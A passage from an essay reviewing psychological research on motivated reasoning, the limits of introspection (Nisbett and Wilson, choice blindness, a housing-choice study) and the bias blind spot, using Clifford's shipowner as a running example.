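The shading is less of a problem in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele. They studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters' estimates of relevant facts moved towards the side they had to argue, and so did their confidence in its case. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they survived an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Offering ten times as much money for accurate answers did not remove them, which suggests that the debaters believed what they reported. (Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier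 used assigned roles in a mock legal dispute.)

Debaters want to win, but they also prepare by thinking up arguments for one side, and that preparation might persuade even someone who did it as a chore. Because the sides were assigned at random, we can conclude that the role changed the debaters' beliefs, but not how much of the change came from wanting to win.

Qiao used a task with no arguments. Participants saw a coloured ball and estimated the probability that it came from Urn X rather than Urn Y. There were two carts, each with its own pair of urns, and participants did not know which cart the computer had used. In one part of the experiment, they earned the same amount whichever urn the ball came from. In the other, they earned more if it came from Urn X. They knew the prior probabilities in both parts, so they had no private knowledge to draw on.

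The extra money raised their estimates for Urn X by only 1.7 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between people. More than 60% of participants gave weight to both carts, and their estimates moved by only about half a point. About 17% seemed to pick whichever cart best explained the ball and then reason as if it were certainly the right one, and their estimates moved by 8.4 points.

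Picking one explanation leaves more room for a wish to influence the conclusion than weighing both does. Suppose that in the first cart, 80% of the balls in Urn X and 40% of those in Urn Y are purple, and that in the second cart these figures are reversed. Someone who draws a purple ball and weighs both carts equally should stay at 50% for Urn X. Someone who settles on the first cart should say 67%, and someone who settles on the second should say 33%. A purple ball is equally likely from either cart, so a slight preference could decide which one a person settles on, and their arithmetic would be correct either way.

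Other experiments with assigned payoffs conflict with each other. As Qiao recounts, Mayraz found in 2011 that randomly assigned stakes shifted beliefs towards the outcome that paid better, especially when people were more uncertain, while Barron found roughly Bayesian updating in 2021 and no significant tilt towards good news. The wish to win a few dollars in an urn experiment may be too weak to tell us much about how people reason about a career or a marriage. The studies of experts and debaters involve stronger motives but are messier. Together, these studies are good evidence that a stake can change what people conclude, by an amount that depends heavily on the person and the setting.

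### Choosing a belief by its expected value

These experiments don't show how the stake affects belief. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes a model with two unconscious stages. First, a person uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. Then they calculate how much they could expect to gain or lose by accepting each one, and they consciously believe the one with the highest expected value. Pascal argued that people should decide whether to believe in God in roughly this way, and Rigoli suggests that they already form many of their beliefs like this.

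Suppose the first stage gives a 20% probability that the climate is changing dramatically and an 80% probability that this is a hoax. For this person, accepting climate change is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not. The expected value of accepting it is

10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

If accepting the hoax hypothesis has an expected value of 2 and accepting climate change has an expected value of 3.6, the person comes to believe in climate change, even though the first stage put the odds at 4 to 1 against it. In the model, confidence is the difference between the two values, here 1.6, so how confident the person feels depends partly on how much the belief is worth to them.

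Another of Rigoli's examples shows how a small incentive changes the standard of proof. James has told people that he believes in climate change. Being right is worth 5 to him and being wrong is worth 2, but he also gets a bonus for not having to change his mind. If the bonus is 1 and the probability of climate change is *p*, he keeps his belief as long as

6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

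Without the bonus he would change his mind when the probability fell below 50%. If he cared more about accuracy, so that being right was worth 10, he would keep his belief only while the probability was above 44%. Accuracy goals and directional goals can therefore operate at the same time, as Kunda thought.

The model needs a way to stop people believing absurd things for a large enough prize. Rigoli says that value levels off as payoffs grow, so even a billion dollars would not persuade someone that Vladimir Putin is the American president. But this limit isn't enough, and the model also has to assume a penalty for being wrong. In the first example, if accepting the hoax hypothesis is worth 2 whether or not it is true, accepting climate change is the better choice at any probability above zero, and no evidence could change the person's mind.

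This extends the jealous husband's calculation to beliefs in general. It implies that wanting something to be true makes no difference by itself, and that only the consequences of believing it matter. If James would be happier in a world without climate change, he would be happier in that world whatever he believed, so the benefit adds equally to both options and cancels out. Rigoli counts this in the model's favour because reviews have found mixed evidence that people overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and more consistent evidence, though from fewer studies, that the consequences of error affect their estimates. In one experiment, people judged how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard, and they gave higher estimates when the father could still put up a fence.

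Qiao's experiment does not fit this part of the model well. Participants received the extra money whenever the computer had chosen Urn X, whatever they believed, so the money should not have affected their beliefs. It didn't for most people, but it did for those who settled on a single explanation. Rigoli could reply that expecting to win is pleasant in itself and therefore a benefit of believing, but that would weaken the claim that the model predicts no optimism. Rigoli aims to make the theory precise and leaves open how often people reason this way.

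In *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* (2024), David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argue that a wish can supply extra evidence, whereas in Rigoli's model a person weighs the evidence fairly and the wish then overrides the result. On their account, people who adopt a goal begin to have feelings about what they learn, which may be better or worse than they expected, and they treat those feelings as information. The feelings tend to support the conclusion that suits the goal. Two groups with the same priors and opposite goals can then follow Bayes's rule exactly and reach opposite conclusions. Melnikoff and Strohminger report five studies that support their model.

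Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both start at even odds that the defendant is guilty, then hear perfectly balanced testimony. Each feels that it went well for their own side. If each treats this feeling as evidence for that side with a likelihood ratio of 2, the prosecutor ends up 67% sure that the defendant is guilty and the defence lawyer 33% sure. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. But if each would have had the same feeling whether or not the defendant was guilty, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1, and both should have stayed at even odds.

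On this view, a randomized experiment can show that a goal changed people's conclusions without showing that anyone broke Bayes's rule. A person could be engaging in motivated reasoning while also updating by Bayes's rule, although people who raise the priors objection treat Bayesian updating as the unmotivated alternative.

### One case seen from the inside

Murrie and colleagues could detect the influence of the hiring side because they had two groups of experts to compare. A single expert's score doesn't allow this comparison. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the averages are 0.6 standard deviations apart. If an expert gives an offender exactly the average prosecution score, that score is only 1.2 times as common among prosecution experts as among defence experts, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from it about who had hired her.

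The expert knows who hired her, but she doesn't know what score she would have given if the other side had hired her. If she rereads the file, she will find passages that support her score, whether or not her employer affected how she weighed them. If a colleague accuses her of bias, she can reply that her reading of the file comes from years of experience. She may be right, just as the second shipowner may be right about old ships.

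Clifford's shipowner is in the same position. Looking harder at his reasons is unlikely to show him what he would have concluded if he hadn't wanted the ship to be seaworthy. An opinion he had written down before he had any money in the ship would be more useful.

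## What people can and cannot observe about their own reasoning

The forensic expert can point to the passages that led to her score, but she can't tell whether her employer affected how she read them. We should expect this if people can observe the steps in their reasoning through introspection, but not what selected them.

Whether that premise is true depends on what we ask her to report. She might report the content of a thought, such as "he has been violent before". She might say which factors influenced her judgment, such as the offender's age or the lawyer who hired her. Or she might describe the process that combined those factors, including the weight she gave each one and why she stopped reading when she did.

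Most researchers accept that people know the content of their own thoughts fairly well, though some philosophers dispute even that. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) presents Peter Carruthers's theory that people work out what they are thinking much as they work out what others are thinking. The main difference is that they have extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images. The psychological experiments mostly test whether people know what influenced their thinking and how they reached their conclusions.

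### Reasons that a stranger could have guessed

When somebody asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind, but you can't say how you found it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are similarly unaware of how they make judgments and choices, but do have an explanation ready. They thought these explanations came from general theories about what causes what. Somebody who says "I enjoyed the party because I liked the people there" may only be saying why people usually enjoy parties.

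One man insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right about that step, but he had no idea what had brought his uncle's name to mind. Similarly, the shipowner could report that he thought of the storms his ship had survived, but not why he thought of them instead of the repairs.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to wait until they have seen everything. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Knit or sheerness would have seemed a better reason, but the pairs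 did not differ in either. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false account of why they did or thought something.

An older experiment by Norman Maier shows that people can also miss what helped them solve a problem. They had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within a minute, most tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found did not help people solve the problem, and all of them credited the twirling instead.

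Nisbett and Wilson also used a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows to test where such explanations come from. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments.

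The readers' reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what influenced ratings of intelligence but wrong about the other three qualities, where the correlation between the readers' reports and the real effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

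The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics objected that they had never properly defined the "process" that people supposedly couldn't observe, and that they had used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application data found signs that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Each correlation in that study was also calculated from only five details. With so few, a correlation of −0.31 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.79, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

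Group results also make it hard to show that a particular person is mistaken. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across eight word pairs, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. But about half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, so a student who said "Tide is the best-known detergent" may well have been right about their reason, and the experimenters could not tell which students were wrong.

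### Defending a choice they did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to catch individuals giving mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. In their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, they complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited in the field yet had no continuing programme of experiments.

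Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, he secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

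Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included swaps that participants reported noticing afterwards. They noticed no more of the swaps when the two faces looked less alike. They described the face in front of them and gave reasons for preferring it, some of which could not have been true. For instance, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

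Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but those interviews relied on the same people being frank. How often people miss a swap also varies a good deal. Hall (2010) reported that shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In Sauerland (2014), *This is the person you selected*, participants missed only 27% of swaps at the time in choices based on preference.

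A false explanation of a choice may later become true. In a later study with faces, Johansson (2013) had participants choose again from the same pairs. They were now more likely to pick the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. They seem to have acquired the preference after the fact, like the people who came to prefer a holiday they wrongly thought they had chosen. Someone who explains a choice, comes to believe the explanation and then acts on it will not easily see, looking back, that the explanation came after the choice.

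These experiments show that people can confabulate without it showing in how they sound, but not that they confabulate about choices nobody tampered with. A participant who misses the swap may be able to remember which face she chose, but not try to while she is looking at the photograph in her hand. If she tried, she might also recall her real reason. A few participants did give their real reason. One who was holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had chosen her for her smile, but the smile belonged to the face she had originally chosen.

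Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to help people remember how they had made their choices. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, but for one of each student's three swapped choices, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer asked students to return to the moment when they first saw the two faces, then asked what they had looked at, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. She never asked "why", and if students began to generalise or justify themselves, she brought them back to that moment.

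Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview (20 of 25), compared with 33% without one (16 of 48). Some of these detections were doubtful, including those by students who noticed nothing until they heard about the trick and then picked out the right photograph. The difference remains if we count only students who noticed at once or immediately identified the photograph when questioned afterwards (68% with an interview and 19% without).

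The interviews also produced much richer accounts. One student described laying one face over the other like a tracing, and another imagined the woman queuing at a bakery. Petitmengin and colleagues take the high detection rate as strong support for these descriptions. But the interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the photographs, which would help them spot a different face even if they invented everything they said about how they chose. The students who had no interview explained their choice while looking at the wrong photograph, so they had something misleading to describe. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking the descriptions more directly by comparing what students say about where they looked with a recording of their eye movements.

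### Reading one's own argument as someone else's

People may judge their own reasoning poorly even when they can read it word for word. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), 237 people solved five short logic problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and an argument attributed to another person, and could change their minds. For one problem, the argument was actually their own, and the researchers told them that they had originally given a different answer.

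"The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" (Trouche et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which people gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's. One of these was actually their own. About half said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

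Participants' loyalty to the answer they thought they had given may explain part of this. Loyalty alone doesn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, but they may have done so because they understood the problems better the second time. A second experiment, with 174 people, addressed that possibility by adding an earlier stage. Participants first gave a quick answer, then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. They then saw their own argument presented as another person's.

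On the key problem, reviewing their own reasoning did not help people separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Those who later failed to recognize their own arguments when these were presented as someone else's had kept 76% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones while writing the arguments. The likelihood ratio was 0.95 (0.76/0.80), so keeping an answer was no evidence that it was right. When the same people judged the arguments as someone else's, they accepted 57% of those for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.9. Acceptance was therefore modest evidence that an answer was right, although they also rejected many good arguments.

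These figures come from 86 people, and they leave out everyone who recognised the trick, who were more often the people with the right answer. The same pattern in two experiments is reassuring, although the same team ran both. Nobody cared which answer was correct, so the experiments say nothing directly about wishes. But they do show that people can know the full content of an argument and not realise how leniently they are judging it. (Whether outside reviewers are a good remedy is a separate question.)

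### Choosing between homes

The best evidence that people do know how they reason comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies, with 1,144 Americans, used a method that avoids several problems with older methods.

In the first study, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each pair of homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts.

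The researchers then worked out from the 100 choices how much each attribute had actually mattered. In the simplest model, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by how well the home does on that attribute, and adds up the results:

value of a home = weight₁ × attribute₁ + weight₂ × attribute₂ + … + weight₉ × attribute₉

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else nothing. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Home A is then worth 0.715 to them and home B 0.555, so they should usually choose A. A computer can work backward from all the person's choices to find the weights that best predict them. If those weights match the ones the person reports, the person knows what influenced their choices.

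Not everybody chooses this way. Some people look only at the attribute they care about most. Others treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full calculation. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked people wrong for accurately describing a shortcut.

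The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted ones was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second study, in which each participant saw a different set of homes, and 0.57 in a third, in which people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. About half the participants in the housing studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When the researchers excluded everyone who did this, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

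These people might have been making the kind of plausible guess that Nisbett and Wilson described. To find out, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all the choices one original participant had made, and paid the observers according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The original participants, who earned nothing for accuracy, had much higher correlations and so passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set.

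Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likeliest explanation for the participants' advantage, but accept that they have not proved it. Something else might have helped, such as participants already knowing their own tastes. Someone who knows from experience that she hates small flats could report a high weight for size without observing how she made these particular choices. But people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the participant in age, background and so on did no better than other observers.

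The results surprised specialists. When told about the housing task, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

We can no longer reasonably say that people are generally unaware of what influences their choices. A forensic expert may well know which passages in a case file mattered most to her, and roughly how much they mattered.

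### What the weights leave out

Even so, she might not be able to tell whether her employer had influenced her. Nobody in the housing study had a reason to hide how much they cared about kitchens, from the researchers or from themselves. Morris and colleagues point out that people may prefer not to know about the social biases that affect their choices. They add that most decisions do not come with a table of attributes, and that people may be less aware of influences nobody has listed for them.

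A wish may also affect a judgment without being one of the attributes a person weighs. In the experiment on hiring a construction manager, a man could accurately report that he had given experience the most weight without knowing that he had done so because the better-educated candidate was a woman. Similarly, a shipowner who accepts the first favourable survey, but would have demanded three unfavourable ones, might give each report the weight he says he does, while his wish affects how many reports he reads. The table has no row for this kind of influence, and participants in the housing study did not have to report anything like it.

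This is an inference that no experiment described here has tested, and there is a decent argument against it. The weight someone gives to a home's size is partly a fact about what they would have chosen if the home had been smaller. Participants in the housing study reported such facts well, so it must be possible at least sometimes to know how one would have decided in other circumstances. But they had made 100 similar choices and could see how their decisions changed with the homes, which helped them. The shipowner is deciding about one ship, and he wants the same answer throughout.

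An adapted version of the housing study could settle much of this. Each participant would judge a hundred imaginary ships, reading surveyors' reports one at a time and stopping whenever they liked. A coin toss before each ship would decide whether they earned a bonus if the ship was actually sound or if it was actually unsound, and they would earn a further reward for an accurate verdict. Researchers could then estimate how much weight each participant gave to different kinds of report, and how much more evidence they demanded before accepting the answer that paid less. Participants would report what they thought both figures were for themselves, and paid observers who had seen the whole record would try to estimate the same figures.

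If the inference is right, participants should beat the observers on the weights but not on the extra evidence they demanded. If they beat the observers on both, people can observe at least one way a wish selects their reasoning, and premise 2 is too strong. The experiment would need a comparison group with a reason to stop at different points that doesn't involve a wish, such as a heavy fine for wrongly calling a ship sound. Without that group, a poor result on the extra evidence might only show that people find it hard to report when they stop, whatever the cause.

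Morris and colleagues suggest a simpler experiment on the same question. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes. If people exposed to such cues could report how their own weights had changed, their reports would be hard to explain as guesses.

### Whether introspection can improve with training

People's accuracy in the housing and film studies ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested reasoning ability, attention and experience as explanations, but none clearly accounted for the differences. Morris and colleagues suggest that some people may have paid more attention to what was going on in their minds as they chose. Several kinds of psychotherapy try to train this sort of attention. If guiding people's attention this way made their reports more accurate, that would be evidence that the reports depend on introspection and that introspection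 can improve.

They have proposed this experiment but not carried it out. Nisbett and Wilson left the same possibility open in 1977, acknowledging that their studies did not show what people might report if interrupted in the middle of a judgment or coached in introspection. Petitmengin's interviews come closest to testing this, and they show that careful questioning can help people recover a memory they would otherwise not have used.

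Training in self-observation might teach a shipowner to notice when he feels relieved and wants to stop investigating his ship, or when the thought of its repair records makes him want to do something else. He would still have to infer the cause of the feeling, since he may want to stop only because he is tired of reading reports. Training might help him notice that he stopped after one good report, but it is less likely to help him work out whether he would also have stopped after one bad one.

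Practising introspection could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no better at reporting how they had chosen. A person practising introspection would therefore need a scored test like the housing task to find out whether they had improved, because they could feel that they understood their choices and still be wrong about them.

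## Why people who check themselves for bias find none

People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, a pattern called the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which forensic examiners tended to regard bias as a problem in other examiners' work and saw much less of it in their own. Doctors likewise tend to think that gifts from drug companies influence their colleagues but not themselves. Any one examiner or doctor may be right, but most of them can't be less biased than the typical member of their profession.

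Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated the bias blind spot in 2002. They gave people short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. People rated themselves as less biased. The researchers found no such gap for three ordinary shortcomings: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. They took this as a clue to the cause. People can notice the dread they feel before a speech, but bias comes with no particular feeling for them to notice.

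These studies were small, with 24 to 91 participants each. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the comparison with 969 people, mostly Americans but including 45 students in Hong Kong. The gap was 1.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), slightly larger than the original 0.86. In the largest sample, people rated their own bias at 4.7 out of 9 and other people's at 6.5.

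The replication also found a gap of 0.34 for the ordinary shortcomings, which the original study was probably too small to detect. The gap for biases was still clearly larger, so the difference is still a clue, but a weaker one. People apparently flatter themselves even about faults they can feel, and this habit probably explains some of the blind spot.

Telling people about a bias does little to help them see it in themselves. Chandrashekar and colleagues had 621 Americans compare themselves with the average person on traits such as dependability and selfishness. The participants then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Only 18% said an objective measure would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves.

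This may be reasonable, even though it looks like stubbornness. Suppose that 75 people in 100 rate themselves above the median. Only 50 can be right, so at least 25 of the 75 have overrated themselves. One of the 75 who knows nothing else should see at least a one in three chance of being among them, and can still answer "probably not me". All 75 could reasonably give that answer, though at least 25 would be wrong, so it would be a mistake for any of them to feel sure.

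### Looking inward and seeing things as they are

The usual explanation, given in Pronin's review, is that people judge themselves by introspection and others by behaviour. Pronin and Kugler tested this in 2007 by describing biases to Harvard students and asking how they had decided who was prone to them. The students relied more on searching their own minds for suspicious thoughts and motives when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging other students.

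Another explanation is naive realism, the sense that one simply sees things as they are. A shipowner who thinks this way treats his opinion that his ship is sound as a plain fact, so he has no reason to check himself for bias. When a rival reads the same repair records and calls the ship rotten, the owner wonders what is wrong with the rival. The two explanations complement each other, since naive realism would stop him from checking and introspection would reassure him if he did.

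Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection explanation against two rival explanations in experiments with 653 and 404 people from Canada and the United States. They did not test naive realism. The blind spot appeared for all eighteen biases they tried, but the effects, 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations, were less than half the size that Chandrashekar and colleagues found.

The results gave little support to the introspection explanation. Participants reported looking inward about equally when judging themselves and others. In both cases they said they relied more on behaviour, though this preference was slightly weaker when they judged themselves. Those who leaned more towards introspection for themselves had only slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.11). However, this test depends on people knowing how they reached a judgment. Participants in the housing study were often wrong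 about which shortcuts they had used, so the result is weak evidence against the explanation.

Mandel and colleagues preferred a simpler explanation. Before each question, participants read a statement like "psychologists have claimed that some people show" the bias. When they then rate the average respondent, they may just repeat that claim, which told them nothing about themselves. If so, ratings of others should vary less than ratings of oneself, and more of the ratings of others should fall in the upper half of the scale. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others in the upper half on average, compared with 50% who rated themselves there.

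But a real blind spot would produce the same results. People who think others are more biased will rate them higher. Self-ratings should also vary more, because each participant is describing a different person, whereas ratings of others all describe the same average respondent. One of the 2002 studies gives the idea better support. Participants also rated one of their parents, and they saw about as much bias in themselves as in the parent, but more in the average American. People can't introspect into a parent's mind, so the introspection explanation predicts that they would see more bias in the parent than in themselves, unless affection closes the gap.

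Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, tested for the blind spot without describing any bias to participants. They gave about 1,000 people sixteen everyday situations. In one, a professor evaluates Bill, a job candidate she likes who has an average publication record. Half the participants predicted how a professor called Nancy would rate him, and half predicted how they would rate him themselves. Participants expected earlier opinions to influence other people more than themselves (a gap of 0.43 standard deviations). A second study with another 1,000 people found the same for choices that might show prejudice about sex, age, race or class. So the blind spot doesn't depend on telling people that a bias is common. The way participants interpreted the scenarios might still contribute, since they knew almost nothing about Nancy except that she liked Bill, and may have assumed that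 this detail was included for a reason.

In a third study, Wang and Jeon asked people to make predictions about themselves and another person side by side, and the gap disappeared. This seems to have happened because participants saw less bias in the other person than a comparison group did, rather than because they saw more in themselves. However, no group judged only themselves, so the study can't rule out that participants also became a little harder on themselves.

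### Whether intelligence helps

Cognitive ability doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich compared people's blind spots with their self-reported scores on American college entrance tests, a test of reflective thinking and questionnaires about thinking style. As Mandel and colleagues recount, people who scored higher had larger blind spots, if anything. Being less biased doesn't seem to explain this, since the size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the actual tasks.

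Later results are mixed. In 2015, Scopelliti and colleagues found no link between the blind spot and verbal scores, and a small link in the opposite direction with mathematics scores. Mandel and colleagues, who gave people an ability test instead of asking for old scores, found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot in both of their experiments. More able people rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated everyone else as more biased in the second.

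The second experiment also measured six biases directly. More able participants were less prone to three of them. A larger blind spot went with less actual bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to judge attractive people too favourably in other respects. Each participant did only one version of each task, which is a crude way to measure one person's bias, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Still, the results don't suggest that people who think they are unusually impartial actually are.

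### Knowing that the method was biased

Most of these explanations assume that people lack evidence of their own bias. Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014), in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, gave participants that evidence. In their first experiment, participants took a test, heard that they had done badly, and then assessed how good the test was. The experimenters led some to use an openly biased method, which was to concentrate on the test's weaknesses, and others to use an openly objective one. A third group chose their own method. In two further experiments, participants rated paintings using either an openly biased or an openly objective method.

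Across the three experiments, people who used a biased method rated it as relatively biased and made biased judgments. They still claimed afterward to have been relatively objective.

Before using the method in the third experiment, participants also predicted how biased it would make them. Afterwards they considered themselves more objective than they had expected to be.

Hansen's findings cast more doubt on self-examination than the experiments on introspection do. The people who chose between identical stockings at least did not know that position had affected them. Hansen's participants knew how they had reached their judgments and had criticised the method themselves, but they did not apply the criticism to the result. They were like a shipowner who admits that he consulted only surveyors who pass every ship, agrees that the method was bad, and still thinks his verdict was fair.

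Hansen's participants may have believed they had corrected for the method's bias. A teacher who knows she is fond of a pupil might mark his essay more strictly and then sincerely call the mark fair. If the participants tried something similar, they corrected too little, because their judgments were still biased.

Naive realism could plausibly explain why their confidence grew. Before they rated any paintings, they could think only about the method, much as an outsider would. Afterwards they could also think about the paintings, and a painting they had rated highly presumably looked good to them. If that is right, people may judge their own bias more accurately before they start a task than after they finish it.

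### Biases that people admit to

The main exception is morally motivated reasoning. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) argue in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* that people sometimes think they ought to be biased, and so have no need to hide the bias from themselves.

In the first study, 347 people said whether they believed claims about subjects such as God, free will and the feelings of animals, what their evidence supported, and whether believing each claim would make them better or more helpful people. In one version, they estimated what a perfectly objective listener would conclude after hearing everything they could say, which is close to Kunda's idea of a dispassionate observer. When people thought their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it 17% of the time. For the 20% of beliefs with the most moral value, they did so 43% of the time,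 and they generally felt justified.

This finding fits poorly with Kunda's theory that people give up a conclusion they can't defend to a dispassionate observer. The conflict is weaker than it seems, though, because "did not favour" included evidence that was evenly balanced, so some of these people were using morality to choose between equally supported conclusions.

The next two experiments used a pair of real studies from the 1990s about tipping in Houston restaurants. One found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips, and the other found no difference. Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 1,070 people a description of one study's methods and told only some of them its result. Learning the result lowered people's opinion of the study that found a racial difference, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 7, but did not change their opinion of the other. Prior beliefs don't easily explain this, since people in a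 separate sample had guessed, without much confidence, that Black customers tipped less.

Participants then rated how much their evaluation had depended on their view that judging someone's tipping by race is disrespectful. Those who had read the unwelcome result reported the most influence, 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among those who had read the welcome one. Across all groups, 74% said the influence had been about right.

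The third experiment, with 700 people, directly compared how biased participants thought they and others had been. While 70% accepted the study that did not find a racial difference, 53% accepted the one that did. People who accepted this unwelcome study showed the usual blind spot, as they thought that concern about disrespect had affected other participants more than themselves. Those who read it but did not accept it thought they had been as biased as everyone else. Participants as a whole still thought that wishful thinking had biased others more than themselves.

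A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used a Dutch study of puberty blockers for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Some participants read that the patients' psychological functioning had improved, and others read that their dysphoria had not improved. People who worried most about teenagers having treatment and regretting it were less willing to accept the first result and more willing to accept the second. People who worried most about teenagers going without treatment they needed showed the opposite pattern. Both groups tended to cite the relevant worry as a reason, and more than three-quarters of participants said they had given each worry the right weight. They were doing what Mele describes, demanding more evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would be worse.

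It is less clear how the participants knew they were biased. Someone who has just rejected a study about race and then reads a question about disrespect can work out that the two are probably connected, but so could a stranger. Cusimano and Lombrozo checked that people weren't simply claiming any respectable motive, and found that those who had read the unwelcome result did not report more concern about judging people by sex. But a stranger would also have guessed race rather than sex, so the participants may have inferred their bias from what they had done, without observing it directly. For most practical purposes, inferring it would be just as good.

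Many of them also did nothing obviously wrong. In the third and fourth experiments, the people counted as rejecting a finding included those who had only withheld judgment. It can be sensible to wait for a second study before believing something that would do harm if it were false.

### Approving of biased belief

People extend the same permission to others. Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, an earlier review, describes an experiment about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. Participants agreed that his evidence showed this, but they judged him more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%.

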